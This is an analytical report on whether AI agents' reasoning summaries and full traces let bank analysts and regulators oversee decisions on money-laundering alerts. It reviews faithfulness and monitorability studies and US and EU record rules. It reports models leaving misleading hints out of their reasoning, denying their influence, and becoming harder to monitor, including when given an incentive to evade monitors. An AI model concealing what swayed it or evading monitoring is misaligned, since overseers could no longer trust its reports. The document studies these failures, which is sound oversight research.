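Omissions matter more when readers don't notice them, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests that they often don't. The researchers inserted different kinds of errors into chains of reasoning, then asked people to find them and to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the model and trusted it. In 27.5 per cent of the trials with an omission, participants missed the error and gave a score of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for invented content. People who agreed with the model's conclusion tended to trust it even when its reasoning was flawed.

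The participants read flawed reasoning rather than summaries of it, but the restaurant's analyst is in a similar position. "Seasonal trade" is a plausible explanation, nothing in the summary contradicts it, and she can't tell from the summary that a branch of the reasoning was left out.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested summaries and full traces on 559 people. Each participant solved ten problems modelled on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary alongside the answer. The summaries significantly increased trust in the model and made it more pleasant to use, but participants who saw them did no better than those who saw only the answer.

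The full trace also had poor results. Participants who saw a trace from an open-weight model with long-winded reasoning did worse than those who saw only the answer. People in every group overestimated their own performance. These results cast doubt on the idea that giving analysts more to read improves oversight, although the trace also appeared at a different moment from the summary, which may have contributed to the difference.

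An auditor uses a trace differently from someone solving a logic problem. She already has the agent's decision and wants to check whether the agent considered a particular fact. She can search the trace for "branch" instead of reading a thousand tokens in order. Fernandes and colleagues suggest prompting people to reason for themselves first, so a bank could have the analyst note what seems odd about the deposits before she opens the agent's summary.

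A display could make the full trace easier to navigate without shortening it. *ReTrace* (2025) tested displays that arrange a trace's steps as a timeline or as nested blocks. One participant noticed from the display that part of the reasoning was verification, which they had not noticed in the raw text. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing the model repeatedly check itself and hesitate, although most linked their trust to how well they understood the reasoning. The displays did not improve accuracy, because the questions were easy and participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly even with the raw trace.

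### The case for a short record

Defenders of summaries reasonably reply that a summary is supposed to leave things out. An analyst with a queue of alerts can't read every trace, and the study by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that doing so might make her worse at her job. Low recall is an advantage if the summary still contains the facts that the decision depends on.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gives this reply some experimental support. For questions that require facts from several documents, the researchers replaced the model's trace with the sentences containing those facts, cut to the trace's length. The model's score changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on one set of such questions, HotpotQA, and improved by 2.2 to 2.7 points on another, MuSiQue. A short statement of the right facts could therefore help the model answer as well as its trace does.

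But the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose those sentences. The restaurant's summarizer doesn't, and a reviewer would dispute whether the distant branch is one of the right facts. The same experiment also suggests that a model may need very little of a trace to reproduce its answer. The trace's final line alone scored within 2.0 points of the whole trace, and removing that line lowered the score by between 2.9 and 8.5 points. If a summary only had to let a model reproduce the answer, "seasonal trade explains the amounts" would be an excellent summary of the restaurant's trace, even though it gives only the conclusion.

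One could also argue that a reviewer can check the decision without knowing how the agent reached it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a model's attempt to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The model answers 27. The full trace shows that early on it took the remainder for 1024 to be 29 instead of 1. A short summary, which the researchers wrote for illustration, hides this mistake, but anyone who repeats the calculation gets 3 and can reject the answer.

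An analyst can check some of the agent's work herself, by adding up the deposits again or comparing them with last year's takings. But she can't settle by calculation whether the restaurant's owner was trying to avoid a report, so for that question she needs to know which explanations the agent considered.

*AbductionBench* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning, from observations to the explanation that fits them best. Across three models, the traces behind correct and incorrect answers looked much alike in form, for example in how heavily they drew on prior knowledge. They differed more in how they handled the competing explanations:

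| Property of the trace | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation stays under consideration | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Share of observations covered | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The first row partly restates the result, since an agent that keeps considering the correct explanation is more likely to settle on it. The other two rows don't depend on knowing the answer, and they suggest that a reviewer should look at how much of the evidence the agent used and how thoroughly it weighed structuring against seasonal trade. A summary that reports only the explanation the agent chose leaves out both.

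The strongest practical argument for summaries is that most alerts are simple. If a sanctions alert matches a customer's name to a listed person born 40 years before the customer, the different dates of birth rule out the match, and a full trace would add very little to a one-line summary saying so.

However, an average over all alerts can hide failures in the harder cases. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 alerts, of which 9,500 are simple and 500 depend on a judgement like the one about the restaurant. If the summarizer always keeps the decisive fact in the simple cases but loses it in 100 of the others, it fails in 20 per cent of the harder cases. The provider could still truthfully report that its summaries retain the decisive fact in 99 per cent of all cases.

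The bank could accept summaries for simple alerts and require more detail for difficult ones, but it would need to tell them apart without relying on the summary. A summarizer that removes hesitation and rejected explanations also removes the signs that a case was difficult. The type of alert, the number of lookups and the token count would be more reliable indicators.

### Missing measurements

None of these experiments used bank alerts. The closest in subject may be Raina and colleagues' study of human rights cases, which also required a model to apply rules to disputed facts. They did not score GPT-5.4's reasoning summaries, even when the summary field contained text, because a summary was "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning. They scored the final legal assessment instead.

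Algaba and colleagues tested whether summaries help to identify wrong answers, but none of the experiments tested whether a planted hint or a deliberate breach of the rules is still visible after summarizing. A bank would want to know both, as well as how often the summarizer omits a fact that the agent noticed and dismissed. There is no basis for assuming that summaries of one model's traces are as good as summaries of another's, or that a score on mathematics problems applies to cash deposits.

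A useful test would begin with realistic alerts, each containing one planted fact that ought to make a reviewer hesitate. An open-weight model would investigate them, and the researchers would keep the runs in which its trace mentions that fact. They would then summarize those traces and count how many summaries retain the fact, how many retain the model's doubt about it and how many add something new. If 240 of 300 summaries retained the fact, the rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of

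0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) ≈ 0.755 to 0.845

The researchers should then give the files to working analysts, since readers can overlook a fact even when the summary includes it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes criteria that would suit this stage: whether readers understand what each step contributes, whether they can find an error and locate its source, and whether their trust matches the evidence. For the restaurant, the researchers would compare how many analysts ask about the distant branch after reading the summary, the full trace or only the deposit records.

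A bank could run such a test on its own closed alerts with an open-weight model, but the result would apply only to the summarizer the bank chose. A commercial provider's summarizer could be better or worse. The provider could run the test on its own traces, but would have to repeat it whenever it changed the summarizer.

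## How far the full trace departs from the model's computation

A bank that obtained all of the restaurant agent's working text still could not tell from reading it whether the text described how the agent decided. Researchers test this by changing something in the question, in the written reasoning or inside the model, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In the standard test of faithfulness, the researcher adds a misleading hint to the question, as in the studies that compared traces with answers, but first records the model's answer without the hint. If the model switches to the wrong answer that the hint suggests, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

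faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

A bank could take a version of the restaurant's alert that the agent escalates and add the old remark, "owner well known to branch, no concerns", to the customer file. If the agent then closes the alert and its trace discusses only the season, the trace has left out the remark that changed the decision.

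Richard Young ran this test on the full traces of 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me*, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, since two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

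Young's second method searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The last column below lists possible equivalents in a bank's files.

| Hint | Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel | Possible equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% | An earlier closure on the same account |
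| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% | A branch manager's opinion of the customer |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% | A risk label from another system |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% | None obvious |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% | None obvious |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion, probably because Sonnet counted a trace only if the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the model's own conclusion. An analyst could still use such a trace, because seeing the remark about the owner in it would prompt her to ask whether the remark deserved any weight. By Sonnet's stricter standard, though, models least often acknowledged the two hints that most resemble ordinary material in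 a customer file.

These rates also depend on the wording of the hints. Young adapted his test from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his standard for acknowledgement was broader and the model may have been updated.

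Some of the switches may also have been due to chance, because Young ran each version of a question only once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an evaluation of the language model Beam, describes a more careful procedure. The testers collected 30 responses with the planted influence and 30 without it. They used one set of responses to select prompts and a separate set to score them, because scoring the first set would have favoured prompts where chance had exaggerated the effect.

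### Hints missing from the answer

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a test of 11 models, several of them closed. In 1,908 trials, Mehta asked the models to think step by step and planted a misleading hint. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5 per cent. When Mehta asked afterwards, the models said in 99.4 per cent of trials that they had noticed the hint, and he concludes that they left it out deliberately.

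The 20.7 per cent does not measure the faithfulness of hidden traces. Mehta searched the models' responses for certain phrases, so a model could have discussed the hint in a trace that he never saw. He also counted every trial, including those where the hint made no difference. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, and Mehta counted this as a failure to report the hint.

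Answers to the follow-up question are weak evidence too, because a model may say it noticed a hint only because someone asked. Mehta acknowledges this. His figures are also hard to reconcile. He lists 317 answers in which a model followed the hint and then denied it, but his follow-up results are consistent with only about 33 denials. Perhaps some models said they had noticed the hint but had not been influenced by it.

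If a bank instructs its agent to report anything that could have swayed it, the agent may report influences that were not there. When Mehta gave models a similar instruction with questions that contained no hint, they reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials. In a separate comparison with hints present, the instruction was associated with a fall in correct answers from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and a rise in answers that followed the hint from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. The trials did not use matched questions, so part of the change may reflect differences in question difficulty.

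### Removing one step at a time

A second test changes the written reasoning and leaves the question alone. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of a model's reasoning, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether its answer changed. If the reasoning has n sentences, the original answer is y, and the answer without sentence i is y₋ᵢ, then

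necessity = number of sentences for which y₋ᵢ ≠ y ÷ n

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks, usually with several hundred examples per task. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, only 0.1 per cent of its steps were necessary, compared with 88 per cent for o4-mini. They conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning, and the main exceptions are models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

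The steps the researchers removed were sentences that the prompt had asked the models to write in their responses, so the experiment does not test the hidden traces of GPT-5.4 or o4-mini. Each time the researchers gave a reasoning model an edited version, it could have worked out the answer from scratch in a trace they could not see.

A low score also has an innocent explanation. A model that can still read the review may not need its earlier notes to classify it. If those notes contain two good reasons, removing one should change nothing, so two independent lines of reasoning would be enough to bring necessity down to zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if there are k independent lines, necessity can be at most 1/k. A necessity of 0.1 per cent is therefore consistent with any number of lines up to 1,000, but they misread the formula as implying at least 1,000, which they reject as absurd.

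The high score for o4-mini warrants just as much caution. When the researchers showed it each review with a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between positive and negative would have matched about half the time. The software may have counted many replies with no readable answer as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found and corrected a related error in another task, where a fault in reading Claude's answers had made 73 per cent of its steps look necessary. The corrected figure was 3.5 per cent.

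Their experiment with conflicting evidence is more relevant to the restaurant. They wrote short reviews with either one clear signal or several opposing ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The conflict raised necessity from 3 to 35 per cent for Claude Opus and from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Written reasons may therefore matter more in a case like the restaurant's, where the season and the distant branch point to different conclusions, than in an alert that one fact resolves.

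### Two experiments inside the model

Li and colleagues examined full traces alongside the activations of open-weight models. In their first experiment, they had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise when the trace identified a flaw. The probe's accuracy proved little by itself, because a classifier given only the text did about as well.

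The researchers then suppressed the pattern the probe had found as the model worked through each case. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it is modest evidence that the reasoning step in the trace played some part in the answer.

The jury of language models that recognised so few of the incorrect analyses agreed fully with the human labels on 42 per cent of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well. If a reviewer misses an error, that therefore does not prove the trace was unfaithful, because she may have had the information and misjudged it.

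In the second experiment, which also used hints, the researchers added an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer to 398 questions. DeepSeek-14B chose that answer on 112 of them, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, then sorted 22 selected cases into changed and unchanged answers without a mistake. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on DeepSeek-14B's final answer did equally well, so the monitor did not need the trace.

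In the selected cases, 73 per cent of traces mentioned the expert. To find out how the endorsement actually worked, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer returned:

restoration = (m_patched − m_hinted) ÷ (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one, measured in the run with copied activations, the run with the hint and the run without it. A restoration of 1 would mean the copied activations had completely undone the hint. In seven tests of this kind, the researchers could not find a specific place in the network that controlled the effect. They could not confirm that the traces that mentioned the expert described the hint's influence correctly, but they caution that this does not make the traces unfaithful.

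### What monitors gain from reading the trace

Google DeepMind researchers are more optimistic about traces from difficult tasks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard enough task. On an easy task, it may write a justification unrelated to how it reached the answer.

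The researchers collected traces from five models on hard science and mathematics questions and on abstract puzzles. A Gemini model then scored whether each trace contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Average scores ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. The researchers had the internal traces of two Gemini models, which Google's customers do not receive, so this is a rare result on the hidden text of commercial models. However, they scored only correct answers and do not present the result as a measure of faithfulness. A trace can contain a complete argument for an answer that the model reached in another way.

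Traces can also help monitors even when they are incomplete. The cheating experiment by Baker and colleagues is the clearest example. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that monitors that saw only a model's actions performed much worse than those that read its trace. In some of the paper's examples, the trace explicitly connects the answer to a planted cue, but the final answer omits the connection. The gap between traces and answers in *Lie to Me*, which averaged about 59 percentage points across all 12 models, is further evidence.

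A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the necessary information or because the monitor doesn't use the information the trace contains. According to Li and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates these two sources of error. In a bank, obtaining the full trace could reduce errors from missing information, and training analysts or giving them more time might reduce errors from unused information.

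If the argument from difficulty holds, full traces would be most informative in long investigations, where the agent has to combine many lookups. It is less clear how informative one would be for the restaurant's alert, because the evidence conflicts but a capable model could decide that six deposits look seasonal without writing anything.

### GPT-6 Astra's traces

Models may have to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than before. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's traces had become harder to monitor. As Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI also described the set of tasks the model can complete without written reasoning as greatly expanded. If handling a bank alert is one of those tasks, the bank has less reason to expect the trace to contain what the decision depended on.

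*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a forum post that quotes the system card, explains that the evaluations measured how much incriminating information Astra's trace contained about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and with an incentive to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

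OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evidence that models like Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which OpenAI told them to do so. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and its evaluations suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These findings offer some reassurance, but an agent can leave out what decided a bank alert without trying to evade anyone.

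Press reports linked the change to a looped architecture, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times and can reason more before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the company described the traces as legible and informative. A bank that negotiates access to full traces could therefore find them less useful after the next model upgrade, even if the provider keeps to the contract.

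### When only the summary is logged

Suppose the remark "owner well known to branch, no concerns" changed the restaurant agent's decision, but the log contains only a summary that attributes the deposits to the season. The analyst reads the same summary whether the remark appeared in the trace and the summarizer left it out, or the trace never mentioned it.

A larger sample does not solve this. Consider only alerts where the remark did change the decision. Let f be the share of traces that mention it, and s the share of those mentions that survive in the summary. If the summarizer never adds the remark itself, then

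share of summaries that mention the remark = f × s

A bank could plant the remark in test alerts and estimate this product. Suppose that it finds 100 cases where the remark changed the decision, and that 35 of the summaries mention it. Very different values of f and s fit that result:

| Traces that mention the remark (f) | Mentions kept in the summary (s) | Summaries that mention it | Summaries that omit it although the trace mentions it |
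|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 35 | 0 of 65 |
| 50% | 70% | 35 | 15 of 65 |
| 70% | 50% | 35 | 35 of 65 |
| 100% | 35% | 35 | 65 of 65 |

In the first row, the summarizer is perfect and the full traces would reveal nothing more about the remark. In the last row, the traces would reveal the remark's influence in all 65 cases that the summaries missed. The bank sees the same 35 summaries in every row, so it cannot tell whether to press the provider for the traces or look for evidence elsewhere. It also can't take a value of f from published tests, because the rates in *Lie to Me* ranged from about 40 to 90 per cent across models.

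Re-running the alert with and without the remark would show whether the remark tends to change the decision, but not whether it was left out of the trace or only out of the summary. Finding that out requires running the hint test with access to both, which only the provider can arrange for a commercial model.

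## What examiners require and whether they can recognise a summary

Only the provider can find out whether the old remark about the owner was missing from the restaurant agent's trace or was dropped by the summarizer. How much this matters to a bank depends partly on which records the law requires it to keep and what its examiners ask to see. US banking rules require evidence, decisions and sometimes reasons. Neither the record-keeping rules under the Bank Secrecy Act nor the regulators' 2026 guidance on models and AI requires a bank to keep an agent's reasoning text. A bank can meet its obligations with a summary or with no reasoning at all, but an examiner could mistake the summary for the agent's reasoning.

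### What US law requires for a closed alert

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must keep federally required records for five years. If it files a suspicious activity report, it must keep a copy and the supporting documentation for five years from the filing date. The restaurant's bank filed nothing, so it must keep its records of the six deposits but has no report or supporting documentation to keep.

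The law doesn't require the bank to explain the closure either, but examiners following the FFIEC manual check whether the bank has a process for documenting such decisions. If the bank's procedure requires a written reason, an examiner can look for one in the file. "Closed, seasonal trade" would probably pass because it gives a reason, and the bank would not need to include the reasoning summary to follow its procedure.

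The position changes if the agent recommends filing a report. FinCEN has described supporting documentation as the records that helped the bank decide to file. If an analyst read the summary before agreeing with the agent, it arguably helped the bank decide, which gives the bank a reason to keep it for five years. It is less clear whether the full trace qualifies, because it shaped the recommendation but nobody at the bank could read it, and FinCEN's description is older than reasoning models.

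### The guidance that leaves agents out

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew US regulators' statement on how banks should manage the risks of models used in money-laundering compliance, along with the 2011 general guidance on models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). It issued new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

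This guidance may not cover either the rule that raised the restaurant's alert or the agent that closed it. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude fixed rules that have no such basis. A rule that flags repeated cash deposits just under 10,000 dollars probably isn't a model by that definition. The guidance excludes the agent because it is agentic AI. If the bank scores its customers' risk statistically, the guidance would cover the score, so the restaurant's low risk rating could get more formal scrutiny than the agent that relied on it.

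According to the OCC, the guidance sets no enforceable standards even where it applies, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are still subject to the general risk-management and governance expectations for banks. Those expectations are too broad to determine what an agent's audit log should contain.

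Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC risk report that lists a "lack of explainability" and evolving methods of validation among the challenges of advanced AI. The OCC also says in the report that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for material financial decisions. In April, the three agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use these systems.

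### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI on 4 November 2026. The bulletin announcing it, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework therefore covers ordinary commercial models, including those banks use to review alerts.

The OCC's AI framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and describes its language as largely permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Still, the framework indicates what an examiner might ask about. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports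 that it identifies transaction monitoring and sanctions screening as areas with potential compliance concerns.

#### Records

The OCC (2026) lists "Documentation & Auditability" as one of the framework's 16 components. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, one of the framework's considerations is keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions. The other National Law Review article advises banks to preserve inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. This list is the article's advice, not the OCC's wording, and it does not mention reasoning text.

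If "reconstruct" means retracing the agent's steps, the restaurant's bank can do that without a summary, using the stored lookups, the disposition and the analyst's sign-off. Those records aren't enough if it means finding out why the agent closed the alert despite the distant branch. The summary leaves out the branch, so it doesn't explain this either, even though it reads like an explanation.

#### Explanations

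The framework also covers how well a bank can explain an AI system's output. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the test is whether someone can trace the output to a rationale that satisfies the bank's legal obligations. The OCC's example is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender tells an applicant why it rejected them.

This test is demanding for a loan refusal but much less so for a closed alert. The bank does not have to give the restaurant's owner a reason for closing an alert that he probably never knew about. An agent that writes "Closed, seasonal trade" could therefore do well on this test even if nobody can determine how it weighed the evidence.

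An examiner might still treat the agent as high-risk because of other factors in the framework. These include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are and whether the bank relies on an outside provider. The bank can reopen the restaurant's alert, but by then the money may have moved on. The National Law Review expects examiners to look more closely at systems that release fraud holds. An agent that closes money-laundering alerts is similar in that its mistakes also allow suspicious activity to continue.

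#### The analyst's information

An examiner's strongest basis for questioning a summary is what the framework says about human oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC considers whether people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The National Law Review adds that oversight may be less effective if reviewers approve large numbers of decisions.

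The restaurant's analyst has the authority to reject the closure, but the summary gives her no reason to. An examiner could argue that she lacked enough information, and could cite the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which summaries increased people's trust in a model without improving their performance. The bank could answer that the branch codes were already in the deposit records. This answer would be more convincing if the bank could show that analysts usually open those records before they approve a closure.

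#### Vendors behind vendors

According to The National Law Review, the framework also covers suppliers that the bank has no contract with. A bank that buys FIS's agent depends on Anthropic for the underlying model and possibly for a second model that writes the summary. The bank remains accountable for the agent's mistakes, although it might not know the second model exists.

The framework covers whether a bank will learn of changes to an outside provider's models and services. An examiner could reasonably include changes to the summarizer, since these can alter a file's contents without affecting the agent's decisions. In their 2023 joint guidance on third parties, the regulators ask banks to consider access to records and audit rights when they negotiate contracts. A bank could use such a clause to seek access to full traces, but the regulators do not tell it to. The OCC proposed further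 third-party guidance in September 2026 (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026).

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It does not require them to record the model's working text. Companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, and banks keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

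These duties probably don't apply to an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and does not name banks' money-laundering checks. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, but that probably makes little difference here. A bank that also used the agent's conclusions to refuse people loans would have to reconsider whether the duties apply.

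The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, goes further than US law on closed alerts. It requires a bank to keep a record of how it assessed a possibly suspicious transaction, including the information and circumstances it considered and the result, even if it decides not to file a report.

"Closed, seasonal trade" would seem to give too little detail under this rule. If the agent noticed the distant branch, the bank arguably considered that circumstance, and a record that relied on the summary would be incomplete. A supervisor might instead accept the stored lookups as the information considered. It is unclear how supervisors will apply the rule to a circumstance that only an AI agent considered, in text the bank never received.

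Other European supervisors have had different priorities. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption. These plans are about keeping a bank running, not explaining an agent's decisions.

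For the restaurant's alert, the rules and guidance compare as follows:

| Text | Status | Does it ask for reasons? | Does it ask for reasoning text? | Would a summary satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act record-keeping rules | Binding | Not for a closed alert | No | The bank doesn't need one, though it may count as support for a filed report |
| FFIEC manual on decisions not to file | Procedures for examiners | Only through the bank's own process | No | Yes, if the process asks only for a stated reason |
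| US third-party guidance, 2023 | Guidance | No | No | The question doesn't arise |
| US model-risk guidance, 2026 | Not enforceable, excludes agents | Not from this agent | No | The guidance doesn't apply |
| OCC framework, 2026 | Resource for examiners | A rationale that meets existing legal duties | It cannot require any | Possibly as a rationale, less so as proof of informed oversight |
| EU AI Act logging duties | Binding for high-risk systems, probably not this one | No | No | No, because the Act asks for a log of events |
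| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Applies from July 2027 | Yes, the circumstances considered and the result | No | Only if it includes those circumstances |

### What examiners appear to know

An examiner who reads the restaurant's summary may or may not know that a second model wrote it. Direct evidence would be an examination procedure that mentions reasoning summaries, or a test of whether examiners can identify different kinds of logged text. The OCC's April bulletin mentions neither, nor does The National Law Review's account of the November framework. Examiners may still know about summaries, since they can read a provider's documentation or ask a bank's engineers. The press reports on examinations in 2026 offer only indirect evidence.

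CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, suggests that examiners were still learning. Its unnamed sources said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas including customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One source said AI came up in every examination. The regulators wanted to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet telling them what to do.

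Some of those questions could help an examiner discover the summarizer. Regulators were asking about vendors and their subcontractors, and a complete answer from a bank using Claude would mention that Anthropic summarizes the reasoning with a separate model. But a bank could list only FIS and Anthropic as suppliers, especially if its staff had not noticed the second model.

Khaleej Times reports that by October the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking whether banks could "clearly track and audit AI agent decisions", who approved the agents' actions and how a bank could shut an agent down. The inquiries focused on areas such as cybersecurity, so the report doesn't show that examiners asked the same questions about money-laundering alerts. If they did, the restaurant's bank could honestly say that it can audit the agent's decisions, and show the examiner a paragraph labelled "reasoning"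 in the file. Unless the examiner asked who wrote that paragraph, neither side would have reason to discuss it further.

The OCC's framework includes a glossary to help examiners, compliance officers and engineers use the same terms. The National Law Review gives agentic systems, hallucinations, prompt injection and guardrails as examples of the terms it covers. An examiner could understand all four and still assume that the text under "reasoning" came from the agent's model. The OCC also disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework, but someone can use a chatbot every day without learning what an API returns.

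The FDIC has also asked for public comments on whether its examinations of banks' technology are effective, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency cited agentic AI among emerging technologies and asked how examiners could tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. This suggests that the FDIC thinks its procedures could be improved, but it is little evidence of what individual examiners know.

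An examiner who recognises a summary also needs the power to act on it. FedScoop mentions a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren urging regulators to reverse policy changes that, in her view, limit examiners' enforcement powers. An examiner could therefore recognise the text in the restaurant's file as a summary and still have no rule that allows them to demand more.

### How a summary comes to be called "thinking"

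The labels in a log often come from a provider's sample code. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, requests a summary of the reasoning, and prints that summary after the label "Thinking:". The documentation calls this output "summarized thinking", but the label omits "summarized".

The printed text shows Euclid's algorithm line by line, ending at 21. The problem is so short that the summary includes every step a reader needs and looks like the complete working. An engineer who reused this code in a bank's alert agent would also put "Thinking:" above the restaurant's summary, where the missing steps matter. Anthropic's documentation explains that the text is a summary, but the analyst and the examiner may never open it.

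Other wording on the page encourages the same mistake. Anthropic advises developers to read the thinking blocks if they want "to see the model's reasoning", although it explains elsewhere that the text in those blocks is a summary. When a program streams the summary, each piece arrives as a `thinking_delta`. An analyst would see the sentences appear gradually on her screen, as if she were watching the agent think.

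The `thinking` field can contain text even when the bank has turned off part of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting called `between_tools`, which stops the model from reasoning before it answers but still returns short progress updates between lookups. An examiner might mistake one of these updates for evidence of careful deliberation.

A gateway can add a second set of labels. LiteLLM defines `reasoning_content` as "The reasoning content from the model" and the `thinking` field as "The thinking from the model". Both descriptions are inaccurate for a current Claude model, because a different model wrote the text.

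One of LiteLLM's examples contains the same paragraph under `reasoning_content`, in a thinking block, and in a field for the provider's own data. If a bank stored all three, the restaurant's file would hold three identical accounts of why the agent closed the alert. An examiner might take the repetition as corroboration, but the software has copied one summary twice.

The model name can also mislead, because a gateway lets an administrator choose the name that the bank's programs use for a model. In LiteLLM's sample configuration, the name `claude-3-7-sonnet-thinking` points to Claude Sonnet 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace by default, while Sonnet 5 returns at most a summary. If the bank's log records only the chosen name, knowing this difference could make an examiner more confident that a summary is a full trace.

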